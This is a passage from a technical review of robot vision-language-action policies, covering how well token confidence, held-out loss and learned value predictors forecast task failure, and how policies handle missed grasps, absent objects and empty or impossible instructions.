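How well familiarity predicts success depends on how much of the task remains. At the start of a rollout, all the attempts at a task look much like the demonstrations, so familiarity helps little in predicting a mistake 200 steps later. This fits the finding that OpenVLA's confidence at the first step barely predicts which attempts will fail. Confidence should track success most closely when the demonstrators agreed with one another, when mistakes change the image in ways that flatten the policy's probabilities,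 and when the robot is near the step that decides the outcome.

Zollo and Zemel found some support for the link when they compared calibration across 22 combinations of policy and task suite. OpenVLA and MolmoAct were better calibrated on the suites where they failed less, but UniVLA and NORA, another token-based policy, showed no clear trend. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because if a policy's average confidence is 0.9 on every suite, that confidence will be closer to the success rate on a suite where the policy succeeds 85% of the time than on one where it succeeds 55% of the time. To check this, Zollo and Zemel gave every attempt in a suite the same average confidence, which explained only some of the trend. They suspect the link is stronger for OpenVLA and MolmoAct because these policies' tokens directly represent dimensions of the movement.

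### Held-out loss and task success

If fitting demonstrations closely were enough for success, policies with lower loss on unseen demonstrations should succeed more often. Researchers have tested this for years, mostly with policies that emit no action tokens. Their studies compare whole policies or checkpoints saved during training, so they don't measure how confident a policy was in a particular failed attempt, but they do show how much the imitation objective leaves out.

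In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on tasks such as lifting a cube and hanging a tool. They tested checkpoints throughout training, with 50 simulated rollouts each, and compared the checkpoint that had the lowest validation loss with the one that succeeded most often. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had a success rate 10% to 100% lower, which means that in the worst case it never succeeded.

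The robot's own movements determine its next observation, so tiny differences between policies can grow. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, isolated this effect with simulated walking robots. To make imitation as easy as they could, they used a deterministic expert and deterministic physics, gave the imitator the same class of network as the expert, and trained it on 1,000 expert trajectories. Validation loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward over 1,000-step rollouts swung wildly, even between consecutive weight updates. When they moved the weights slightly away from a good checkpoint, the loss changed almost linearly while the reward jumped up and down. More data didn't remove the swings, but averaging the weights over recent updates largely did.

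High accuracy at each step can likewise coexist with frequent failure. *Where to Look* (2026) tested a vision-language model that moves a camera towards a target viewpoint, a simpler job than controlling an arm. The model matched the expert's move on 72.1% of recorded states but completed only 9.4% of episodes of about 30 decisions. If every mismatch had caused failure and mismatches were independent, only about one episode in 18,000 would have succeeded. Most mismatches must therefore have been harmless, and per-step accuracy can't distinguish them from the ones that made an episode fail.

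An error measure can account for that distinction. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 VLA checkpoints, all with continuous actions, on a simulated benchmark of 49 tasks, ranking them by error on unseen demonstrations and by success rate. If error predicted success perfectly, the rank correlation would be −1. It was −0.61 for the ordinary error and −0.87 for a version that counted only the decisive moments, such as grasping and fine alignment, and matched the predictions to the way the robot executes them. Long stretches of free movement had dominated the ordinary error, although the robot can carry a bottle along many paths without dropping it.

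The ordinary error ranked checkpoints from different points in training in perfect agreement with their success. But among policies trained on different amounts of data, its correlation with success was +0.90, so policies with larger error tended to succeed more.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, ran a similar comparison on a real arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. The study covers 930 rollouts and four types of policy, including the flow-matching VLAs SmolVLA and π0.5. None of them has token probabilities. Here, more demonstrations brought both a lower held-out error and more successes. But the error predicted success no better than simply counting the demonstrations, and among policies trained on the same demonstrations it didn't predict success at all. Across types of policy the ranking was nearly the reverse of what one would hope for.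 The type with the lowest error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. (Cowling measured errors over different lengths of movement for different policies, which accounts for part of this reversal.)

In 96% of its rollouts, the diffusion policy never left the rest position. The demonstrations contained no example of this failure, because the demonstrator always started eventually. Many recordings began with a pause, so a policy that stayed still matched the demonstrator during those frames. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison, because Cowling scored both over 50 steps of movement. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost the same (4.98 and 5.11), yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Among rollouts in which the arm started, the rates were 71% and 73%. SmolVLA's held-out error also predicted success well in those rollouts (rank correlation −0.81).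 Fit to demonstrations can therefore help predict success while the robot stays in situations that the demonstrations cover.

These results apply only partly to token policies, because SmolVLA and π0.5 train on a flow-matching loss, which isn't the likelihood of an action. For token policies, the comparison of OpenVLA with its compressed version is inconclusive, because the compressed version also ran more slowly. Both kinds of policy share the same general problem, since they learn from recorded successes and then act in situations that their own actions create.

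### Training token probabilities on outcomes

If the training objective is the problem, changing it should make the same probabilities more informative. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) tested this on OpenVLA. The original policy succeeded in 243 of 500 starting configurations of LIBERO-10. Godwin split these 500 configurations into 350 for training, 50 for choosing settings and 100 for the final test.

The training data consist of pairs of observations from the same task, one from a successful rollout and one from a failed rollout, at almost the same fraction of the way through. Let $c^+$ and $c^-$ be the mean selected-token probabilities for the two. The loss is

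$$\left[\max\left(0,\;0.2-c^{+}+c^{-}\right)\right]^2$$

The loss is zero once confidence in the successful rollout exceeds confidence in the failed one by at least 0.2. With $c^+=0.90$ and $c^-=0.92$, the loss is 0.048, and training raises $c^+$ and lowers $c^-$. Godwin left OpenVLA's original weights fixed and trained about 8.4 million additional ones.

For the test, Godwin averaged confidence over the steps so far, computed the AUROC at steps 130 and 260, and took the mean of the two. With the least confident of the seven tokens at each step, the AUROC rose from 0.4485 for the original policy to 0.7327 after training. It reached 0.739 with the mean over tokens, which the loss had targeted. So a policy's own token probabilities can separate its failures from its successes fairly well if it is trained on failures.

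Mean task success on the 100 test configurations fell from 58% to 55%. The three versions Godwin trained with different random seeds succeeded 58, 54 and 53 times. A fall is plausible because the probabilities that now signal risk also select the movements. If training lowers the top token's probability far enough, another token becomes the most likely and the robot moves differently. The loss also doesn't distinguish correct from incorrect movements in a failed rollout, so it can penalise correct ones. To limit this damage, Godwin took the failed observations only from the last 130 steps.

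It isn't clear that the method harms performance, though. On the 50 configurations used to choose settings, the original policy succeeded in 46% of attempts and the retrained versions in 57% on average. With so few configurations, differences of this size in either direction could be chance.

The comparison with simpler detectors is also unstable. Godwin left the policy unchanged and trained three small probes, one linear and two neural networks, to predict the outcome from OpenVLA's hidden features.

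| Risk score | AUROC, 50 validation configurations | AUROC, 100 test configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Original token confidence | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Retrained token confidence | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Linear probe | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Neural probe, current step | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Neural probe, last 25 steps | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Retrained confidence was ahead on the test set, but the 95% interval for its 0.096 lead over the linear probe includes zero (−0.011 to 0.202). On the validation configurations, all three probes did better than retrained confidence. The linear probe has only 4,097 parameters and can't make the robot worse at its task, so an operator has little reason yet to prefer retraining.

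These results have other limitations. Failed rollouts last longer than successful ones, so comparing a pair at 90% of each rollout's length may match a robot placing its last object with one that has been stuck for some time. The AUROC at step 260 covers only rollouts still running, which makes it hard to compare with the value at step 130. Godwin tested a single simulated suite and didn't set an alarm threshold or try stopping the robot.

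### Learning the chance of success as a value

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues leave the policy alone and train a separate predictor $f$ on labelled rollouts. They start from the Brier score of its forecasts. For a given history with a true chance of success $V$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-Y)^2\mid h_t\right]=(f-V)^2+V(1-V)$$

and it is lowest when $f=V$. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, $V$ is the policy's value function if the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The imitation loss leads to the demonstrators' frequencies, while this one leads to the chance of success. In the gripper example, a forecast of 0.97 for every rollout has an expected score of 0.32. The average success rate, 0.665, scores 0.22, and the true values of 0.95 and 0 score 0.03.

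An obvious way to train $f$ is to label every step of a rollout with its final outcome. This is noisy, because a robot may do everything right for 200 steps and then drop the block by accident, in which case 200 good steps get the label "failure". Temporal-difference learning instead trains each prediction towards the next one, and only the last prediction towards the outcome:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(f(h_t)-\bar f(h_{t+1})\right)^2+\left(f(h_T)-Y\right)^2$$

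Here $\bar f$ is a copy of the predictor whose weights change only occasionally, which keeps training stable. The accident now lowers the predictions just before it, and earlier predictions fall only if similar states often lead to accidents.

The researchers gave a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, only the policy's action probabilities. They tested it on tasks it hadn't trained on and, as *SAFE* did, cut off each rollout at the length of the task's shortest one. The table gives the AUROC for the best of five fixed token scores, the network trained with outcome labels at every step, the same network with temporal-difference training, and the best of five detectors that use hidden features.

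| Policy and setting | Best fixed score | Outcome labels | Temporal difference | Best with hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

OpenVLA's token probabilities on LIBERO-10 therefore hold about as much usable information about failure as its hidden features do, even though their averages and maxima predict failure only about as well as guessing. Nearly all of the gain there came from training on outcomes. The temporal-difference loss added only 0.01, though it added much more for UniVLA and for OpenVLA on the real arm. On the Franka arm, no method that used π0-FAST's token probabilities worked well.

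The temporal-difference network's predictions were also better calibrated. On the unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, it had a Brier score of 0.197, compared with 0.364 for OpenVLA's mean token probability. Always predicting the average success rate would score about 0.25 when roughly half the attempts succeed, so treating token probability as the chance of success was worse than ignoring it.

These results don't establish that the level of confidence itself reveals failures. As the researchers define such a predictor, it can use the policy's whole distribution over actions, which shows both which movement the policy favours and how strongly. The network may partly be recognising movements typical of failed attempts, such as going back and forth. A confident failure could then be detectable from the token probabilities even though its token confidence looks normal.

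A learned value can also help the robot choose between movements. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports tests of OpenVLA and the flow-matching policy π0.5 with 50 sampled rollouts per task. On average, a single rollout succeeded 33% of the time, and at least one of 32 succeeded 92% of the time. The paper interprets this to mean that these policies can often produce a good movement but cannot identify it in advance. The 92% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a policy that succeeded by luck in 8% of attempts would have a 93% chance of at least one success in 32 tries.

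Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They sampled several candidate movements from OpenVLA, simulated one step ahead for each, and executed the one with the highest predicted chance of success. This raised OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO by 15%. The method needs an accurate simulator of the scene, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have.

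## Missed grasps and absent objects

The last section's example of the block and the empty gripper was invented, but OpenVLA does sometimes behave this way. *SAFE* shows a simulated rollout in which OpenVLA misses the grasp and goes on to place an object it isn't holding. The behaviour makes more sense one step at a time, because each movement is the one the demonstrations would suggest.

### A missed grasp, step by step

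Suppose the instruction is "put the carrot in the bowl", and in every demonstration the gripper closed on the carrot on the first try. In the rollout below, the gripper comes down slightly to one side of the carrot. A camera records the scene from across the table, and sensors measure the arm's joint angles and the gap between the gripper's fingers.

| Stage | Camera image | Joint and finger readings | What demonstrators did next |
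|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Open gripper coming down near the carrot | Almost the same as in a success | Closed the gripper |
| Close | Fingers moving together, partly hiding the carrot | Hand low, gap shrinking, as in a success | Kept closing |
| Miss | Closed fingers beside the carrot | Hand low, gap of 0 cm instead of 2 cm | Lifted |
| Lift | Closed gripper in the air, carrot still on the table | Hand rising, gap of 0 cm | Moved to the bowl |
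| Move | Closed gripper near the bowl, carrot still on the table | Arm over the bowl, gap of 0 cm | Opened the gripper |
| Release | Open gripper over an empty bowl | The same as in a success | Withdrew |

After the miss, this rollout differs from a successful one only in that the carrot is still on the table and the finger gap is different. The arm's position, its height and the closed gripper all match the demonstrations. A policy that bases its choices on these matching features will lift, carry and release with an empty gripper.

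The gap between the fingers is the clearest sign of a missed grasp, but not every policy receives it. OpenVLA gets only the image and the instruction, and a system that records the gripper only as "open" or "closed" discards the gap. A carrot between the fingers is hard to see in the image. If OpenVLA's 224 pixels cover a metre of table, a carrot 2 cm thick is four or five pixels across, and the fingers hide part of it. A carrot left on the table is easier to see, but no demonstration trained the policy to check for it after a grasp.

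The release can also lead to a second attempt. With the gripper open, the bowl empty and the carrot on the table, the scene looks much like the start of the task, so a policy without memory may begin again.

### Recorded missed grasps

*SAFE* shows the same mistake in two policies, OpenVLA and a reproduction of the flow-matching policy π0. In both rollouts, the paper's failure detector, which had not been trained on either task, raised an alarm as the robot went on to the placing movement. The detector used the policies' hidden features, so those features contained some evidence of the failure by then. But it combined features from many steps, so it may have detected an unusual sequence rather than an empty gripper.

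After a mistake, policies sometimes become unstable or repeat the failed action instead of carrying on. In another *SAFE* example, π0-FAST's movements became unstable after it missed an insertion. The people who labelled the failures also saw policies try the same grasp repeatedly until time ran out. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports unstable grasps and repetition loops as persistent failures of VLAs on a low-cost arm.

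*SAFE* reports that in most of OpenVLA's failed LIBERO-10 rollouts, the arm froze or shook in the middle of the task. *HyperVLA* (2025), which reviewed videos of rollouts on other tasks, names inaccurate grasping as OpenVLA's main cause of failure. These observations are compatible, since a robot can miss a grasp and then freeze, but they don't show how often OpenVLA carried on after a miss.

### LIBERO-PRO and the missing salad dressing

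A policy may also reach for an object that was never there. The best-known example comes from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, who set out to test whether policies that do well on LIBERO have learned the tasks or memorised the movements. They write a task as

$$\mathcal{T}=(l,e,G),\qquad e=(W,O,R_0)$$

Here $l$ is the instruction and $G$ is the condition for success. The environment $e$ consists of the visual setting $W$, the objects $O$ and their starting positions $R_0$. In the standard LIBERO test, everything except $R_0$ is the same as in training, and $R_0$ changes so little that the difference is hard to see. A policy could therefore succeed by replaying one memorised movement for each task.

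LIBERO-PRO makes larger changes. It can alter the objects' colour, texture or size, move them, reword the instruction, or change the background and lighting, in any combination. It can also set a new task with a different target or action, but this can't be combined with the other changes. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA and the flow-matching policies π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. For OpenVLA they used four released versions, each trained on a different LIBERO suite.

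The paper reports success rates above 90% on the standard suites, although *SAFE* reports only 53.7% for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. Success rates fell close to zero when the objects were moved or the task was changed. On LIBERO-Goal with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts, and OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. In a separate test of how far the target could be moved, success for OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero beyond 0.2 units, while π0.5 still had some successes up to about 0.4. The arm headed for the object's old location.

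The policies did better when objects looked different or instructions were reworded. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of this apparent robustness to overfitting, because a policy that ignores an object's appearance isn't affected when it changes. Later results show the same contrast. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports LIBERO-PRO scores for nine policies, including MolmoAct and VLA-0, which both generate actions as tokens. Eight of the nine succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on the object test, but none exceeded 23% when objects swapped positions.

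For the absent-object test, Zhou and colleagues gave the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" but removed the salad dressing. The arm still reached for the bottle's usual position, and its gripper closed on nothing. They describe the trajectory as nearly unchanged, so the arm presumably continued to the basket. Replacing the instruction with random letters also barely changed the movement.

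They conclude that the policy doesn't check whether an object exists before trying to grasp it. Together with the displacement results, this suggests that the policy had learned where to reach rather than how to find the bottle. But the evidence from the removed bottle is weak, because the paper illustrates the behaviour with a single task, doesn't report the number of attempts and doesn't name the policy. If the policy was π0 or π0.5, there were no token probabilities to measure.

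### Asking for something that isn't there

Robots also tend to grasp whatever is available when the requested object is missing. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four policies on 2,000 real demonstrations of putting groceries in a bin, 250 for each of eight objects. They then put one object on the table and asked for another. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot picked up nothing.

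Over 100 attempts each, π0-FAST, π0 and GR00T N1.5 held back in only about 10% to 15%. The best of the four, π0.5, did so in about 40% at most. Only π0-FAST uses action tokens, and the researchers didn't measure its confidence, so these failures may or may not have been confident.

The result is unsurprising because each scene in the demonstrations contained one object and the instruction always named it, so the instruction added no information beyond what was in the image. A policy that ignored the instruction could achieve the same imitation loss as one that followed it. Vo and colleagues attribute the result to the lack of negative examples, in which the requested object is absent and the policy should leave the other objects alone.

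They didn't test this explanation by adding such examples. Instead, they used a separate vision-language model to find the requested object and hide everything else, then trained π0 and π0-FAST on the resulting depth images. Both policies then held back in about 95% of attempts. The extra processing lengthened each π0-FAST cycle from 0.53 to 1.16 seconds when the parts ran one after another.

So π0-FAST can refrain from grasping when its input shows nothing suitable, whereas the policy in the salad-dressing test reached for an empty spot. The difference may be because LIBERO's bottle stood in nearly the same place in every demonstration. A policy trained on more varied positions would need the object in view to determine where to reach.

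### Why a policy might not check its gripper

The simplest explanation for why a policy continues after a missed grasp is that an empty gripper looks too much like a full one. If so, a wrist camera, higher resolution or a measurement of the finger gap should help. But a policy can also fail to use evidence that is in its input, and the imitation loss could explain why.

Suppose that after a share $r$ of grasps in the demonstrations, the gripper is empty and the demonstrator goes back down. In all other cases the demonstrator carries on. A policy that doesn't distinguish the two situations does best by giving "go back down" a probability of $r$ every time. Its expected loss for this decision is

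$$-r\ln r-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

A policy that checks the gripper can bring this loss to zero, so the formula gives the largest reduction in training loss that checking can achieve. This maximum is zero if the demonstrations contain no recoveries, 0.056 if 1% of grasps miss, and 0.50 if 20% do. Rare recoveries therefore do little to train the network to tell a missed grasp from a successful one, even if the image shows the difference clearly.

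The same calculation gives the confidence of a policy that doesn't check the gripper. With 1% recoveries, the policy gives "carry on" a probability of 0.99, whether the gripper is full or empty. With 20%, it gives 0.80 in both cases, so the lower confidence still wouldn't reveal a missed grasp. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Vo and colleagues varied the share of recoveries, so their experiments don't test how much it matters for VLAs.

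If a policy doesn't check whether the gripper is holding anything, it must be choosing its movements based on something else. Researchers call one version of this problem causal confusion, a term from de Haan and colleagues' 2019 work on imitation learning. The policy relies on a cue that accompanied the right action in the demonstrations but wasn't the reason for it. A closed gripper in the air is such a cue. Demonstrators moved to the bowl because they were holding the carrot, but the gripper was also closed and raised each time.

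*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested VLAs for this mistake with a fast-food packing task. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table. The operator packed one and then moved on to the fries, so there was always one burger left on the table just before the fries were packed. When the researchers started the task with only one burger, the models skipped it and went straight for the fries. This is direct evidence that VLAs can mistake a visual cue for progress, although it doesn't involve a missed grasp. If the packaging hid the packed burger, the two situations may also have looked the same, and the policy would have needed memory rather than a better choice of cue to tell them apart.

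Copycat policies instead rely on their own previous action. In a 200-step demonstration where the gripper closes once and opens once, repeating the last gripper command is right about 99% of the time, but wrong at the two steps that matter most, when the gripper should close and when it should open. Wen and colleagues described this copying in policies that receive a history of observations. OpenVLA receives no history, but the image shows whether its gripper is closed, which provides much the same information.

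In *VREgo*, Yu (2026) found something similar in a policy that receives only the current state. The input includes an image, the positions of the hand and objects, and a label for whether the gripper is open or closed. The policy uses flow matching and takes no written instruction, so it isn't a VLA. Its simulated task was to put a block on a tray and then a cube on the block.

Yu repeated each policy call from one episode with altered inputs. Changing the gripper label from closed to open, or the reverse, flipped the policy's next gripper command in 146 of 155 calls. Blanking the entire image never changed the command. On a separate demonstration, blanking the image shifted the predicted hand positions by 5 to 10 mm, so the policy did use the image to predict hand position. The gripper tests show directly which input controlled the gripper, but they cover only one episode.

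The same system also carried an empty gripper to the block, mainly because of its object-tracking software rather than its network. In some grasps, the gripper stopped short of the cube, by a median of 6.7 cm. The software treated any object within 20 cm of a closing gripper as picked up, so the policy's input showed the cube moving with the gripper. A token-based policy with the same tracker could be very confident in this situation, because most of its input would match a successful grasp.

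*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) offers a reason why training favours readings of the robot's own state. Joint readings are compact, so a network can use them to reduce its loss faster than it can learn to use images. The paper found that vision then contributed little when the robot entered a new phase of motion and had to locate a target. It proposes weakening the training updates that come through the joint readings at those moments. The preference for joint readings can't directly explain OpenVLA's missed grasps, because OpenVLA doesn't receive them. But the arm is large and easy to see in the images, so the network could learn to rely on the arm's pose in a similar way.

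### Token probabilities at the moment of a miss

*SAFE* and *LIBERO-PRO* describe what the robots did but don't give token probabilities for those moments. Tang and colleagues recorded OpenVLA's entropy at every step but didn't match its spikes to missed grasps. Karli and colleagues came closer with π0-FAST. The steps their annotator marked as needing help should include those where the robot moved with an empty gripper, but their accuracy figures combine all the marked steps. There appear to be no published token probabilities from an identified missed grasp, so any claim about a policy's confidence at that moment is an inference from behaviour.

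Similar movement is weak evidence of similar confidence, because the policy executes its most probable token however low the probability is. Suppose the token for moving towards the bowl gets 0.95 when the carrot is in the gripper. When the gripper is empty, it gets 0.40, and the other 0.60 is spread over dozens of other tokens. The arm makes the same movement in both cases, but a monitor would detect a large drop in confidence. If the policy that reached for the missing salad dressing was OpenVLA, its confidence could have dropped in this way even though its trajectory barely changed.

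A policy's confidence could also rise after it misses a grasp. Confidence might be low while the policy positions the fingers and high once they have closed, because a closed gripper was nearly always followed by a lift in the training data. An alarm based on low confidence would then have to go off during the approach or while the gripper is closing.

An experiment in a simulator could test whether OpenVLA carries on confidently with an empty gripper. Researchers could pause a successful rollout just after the lift, save the image, move the carrot from the gripper back to the table and render the scene again. They could then run the policy on both images and compare the probabilities of all seven tokens. Choosing the same movement with about the same confidence would show that it does. Rendering the carrot in both places, and then in neither, would show whether the policy responds to the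 gripper or to the table.

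## Missing, meaningless and impossible instructions

When Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad-dressing instruction with random letters, the robot still went for the bottle. A household robot could receive equally useless input if its speech recogniser drops a sentence or picks up a conversation across the room. Policies can act despite such input because, in many of their training scenes, the image alone was enough to predict what the demonstrator would do.

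### What a policy gains by reading the instruction

Write $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the demonstrated movement. On average, the imitation loss can't fall below the entropy of the demonstrators' choices. That limit is $H(a\mid v,\ell)$ for a policy that uses both inputs and $H(a\mid v)$ for a policy that uses only the image. The difference is the most that reading the instruction can take off the loss:

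$$I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(a\mid v)-H(a\mid v,\ell)$$

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is symmetric. It also measures how much the movement reveals about the instruction to someone who can already see the scene:

$$I(a;\ell\mid v)=H(\ell\mid v)-H(\ell\mid v,a)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

The gain therefore can't exceed $H(\ell\mid v)$, the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) derives this bound for VLAs, and *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why policies ignore instructions.

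The LIBERO suites include both extremes. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports, from a parse of the benchmark's task files, that each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes has only one task. The scene therefore determines the instruction, so $H(\ell\mid v)=0$ and reading the instruction adds no information. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene. If they are equally common, $H(\ell\mid v)=\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

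Reading the instruction lowers a policy's loss by the full 2.30 nats only at a moment when the ten tasks call for ten different movements. Without the instruction, the best the policy can do is give each movement a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30 nats, while with it the loss can fall to zero. If five tasks begin with a move to the left and five with a move to the right, reading the instruction lowers the loss on that first move by 0.69 nats. If all ten begin by raising the arm, reading it doesn't lower the loss on that move at all.

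The gain from reading the instruction also shrinks as the robot proceeds, because the image starts to show which task it is doing. Once the gripper holds the wine bottle, only two of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks remain possible (putting it on the cabinet or on the rack), so the gain is at most 0.69 nats. Once the bottle is over the rack, the gain is zero. If the ten tasks require completely different movements in 10 of a demonstration's 200 steps, and the image determines the movement in the other 190, the average gain is 0.12 nats per step.

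When the gain is zero, a policy can ignore the instruction and still reach the same loss as one that uses it. *APT* (2026) argues that training then tends towards the image-only policy because it is simpler, at least when the part of the network that generates actions starts from random weights.

If an autoregressive policy uses only the image and ignores the instruction, its token probabilities are the same whether the instruction is right, wrong or random letters. In a familiar scene, it could therefore carry out a task nobody asked for with the same confidence as in a successful attempt.

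### Success without an instruction

Lian and colleagues tested how well a policy can perform using the image alone by training a flow-matching VLA on all four suites without instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead used policies trained with instructions and removed the instructions only at test time. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. With instructions, all of these policies succeeded in at least 85% of attempts on every suite.

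| Policy | Instruction missing from | Object | Spatial | LIBERO-10 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' VLA | Training and test | 99.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Test | 98.2 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | Test | 56.6 | 68.2 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0 | Test | 26.8 | 28.0 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

The first two rows fit the bound well. LIBERO-10 resembles LIBERO-Object because eight of its nine scenes host one task and the ninth hosts two, so reading the instruction gains at most 0.14 nats, averaged over the ten tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, success falls to about 10%, the score a policy would get by always carrying out the same one of the ten tasks.

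π0 is the exception. It failed in most LIBERO-Object attempts without an instruction, even though the scene determines the task. Perhaps it had learned to use the redundant instruction, or the empty input was so unfamiliar that it disrupted the movement. Either way, the bound limits what a policy gains from the instruction and doesn't predict whether it will use it.

The same problem may extend beyond LIBERO. On two large collections of real-robot demonstrations, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, Lian and colleagues' model reached a training loss of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The first is more than 60% higher, though they call the two comparable. Flow-matching loss isn't measured in nats, so we can't infer from the gap how much information the instructions supplied.

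### When the instruction does select the task

LIBERO-Goal also provides the best evidence that policies can follow instructions. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) kept the starting state fixed and gave OpenVLA-OFT the instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene. They then checked the success conditions of every task in the suite to find out what the robot had done.

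With swapped instructions, the policy completed the requested task in 97% of attempts on LIBERO-Goal. On LIBERO-Object, it completed the requested task in 0% to 1% of attempts and the scene's usual task in at least 97%, even when the requested object was in view. Differences between separate checkpoints don't explain this gap, because a single policy trained on all the suites followed the swapped instruction in 98% of attempts on LIBERO-Goal and in none on LIBERO-Object. The same network's actions can therefore depend on the instruction in one scene but not in another.

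π0.5 behaved much like OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal but not on LIBERO-Object. There it completed the requested task in 28% of attempts, the usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. It had kept some sensitivity to an instruction that added nothing during training, and this disrupted its movements when the instruction and the scene disagreed.

Xie and Alanwar also tried to make a policy ignore the instruction. They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model with the OFT method on LIBERO-Goal and painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each task. The image identified the task, so the policy did not need the instruction. But when the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of attempts, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares.

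They attribute this to OpenVLA's pretraining, which had already taught it to use language, so the instruction fitted the demonstrations before the network had learned what the square meant. In a LIBERO-Object scene, the policy may rely on the layout instead of the instruction because the image encoder already represents the layout well. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that incidental cues, such as small shifts in camera position or background, can become shortcuts that replace the instruction. So a cue that identifies the task doesn't always displace the instruction, and the bound alone can't predict when it will.

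OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 give no token probabilities in these experiments, so their failures aren't evidence of high token confidence, but they do show how a policy that normally relies on the instruction behaves without a useful one. When OpenVLA-OFT was given random letters or an empty string on LIBERO-Goal, it completed the intended task in only 10% to 13% of attempts. In the others, it defaulted to turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it, rather than stopping or trying tasks at random.

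### Six policies that always start

A robot that fails to complete the intended task may have stayed still, tried and failed, or done something else. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured these outcomes separately in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They tested six checkpoints on LIBERO-Goal: NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, their own fine-tuned version of it, π0.5, SmolVLA, Evo-1, and Fast-WAM, which also predicts future video. All six produce continuous movements from random noise, so none has token probabilities.

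Each checkpoint ran every instruction from the same 200 starting states, with the same random seeds and furniture positions, so only the wording differed within a pair of episodes. The simulator checked all ten tasks after every step, for up to 300 steps. An episode counted as a non-start only if the gripper touched nothing, the robot completed no task, and the hand stayed within 5 cm of where it began.

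None of the six checkpoints had any non-starts when the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the robot completed any of the ten tasks, and its normal success rate.

| Checkpoint | Normal success | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" | Most common task when empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0 | 43.5 | 51.5 | 49.5 | Bowl on cabinet |
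| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the team | 92.5 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 63.0 | Wine bottle on rack |
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 86.5 | Bowl on plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Turn on stove |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 34.0 | Bowl on plate |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 68.0 | 64.5 | Bowl on plate |

With an empty instruction, the team's version of GR00T completed some task in 63% of episodes, but it completed the task that belonged to the starting state in only 6.5%. An ordinary success rate counts only the latter, which would have made the policy look nearly inactive.

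SmolVLA completed almost nothing but still moved. With an empty instruction, its gripper touched the stove before anything else in 198 of 200 episodes. With "do something", it touched nothing in 153 episodes, but the arm moved in all of them, typically by about 42 cm at its furthest.

The default task seems to depend on the checkpoint, because all six were tested on the same scenes and their defaults differed. Behavior also varies within a checkpoint. With an empty instruction, π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 episodes and on the stove in 28. When Jang and colleagues repeated the GR00T runs with different noise, the same starting state led to the same outcome in only 47% to 65% of cases.

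They also gave the two GR00T checkpoints instructions that no robot could carry out in that kitchen, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither checkpoint ever held still, and the two completed a task in 61% and 73% of episodes. Instructions about absent objects, such as a banana or a television, had a similar effect on the checkpoint they had fine-tuned, which completed a task in 63.5% of episodes.

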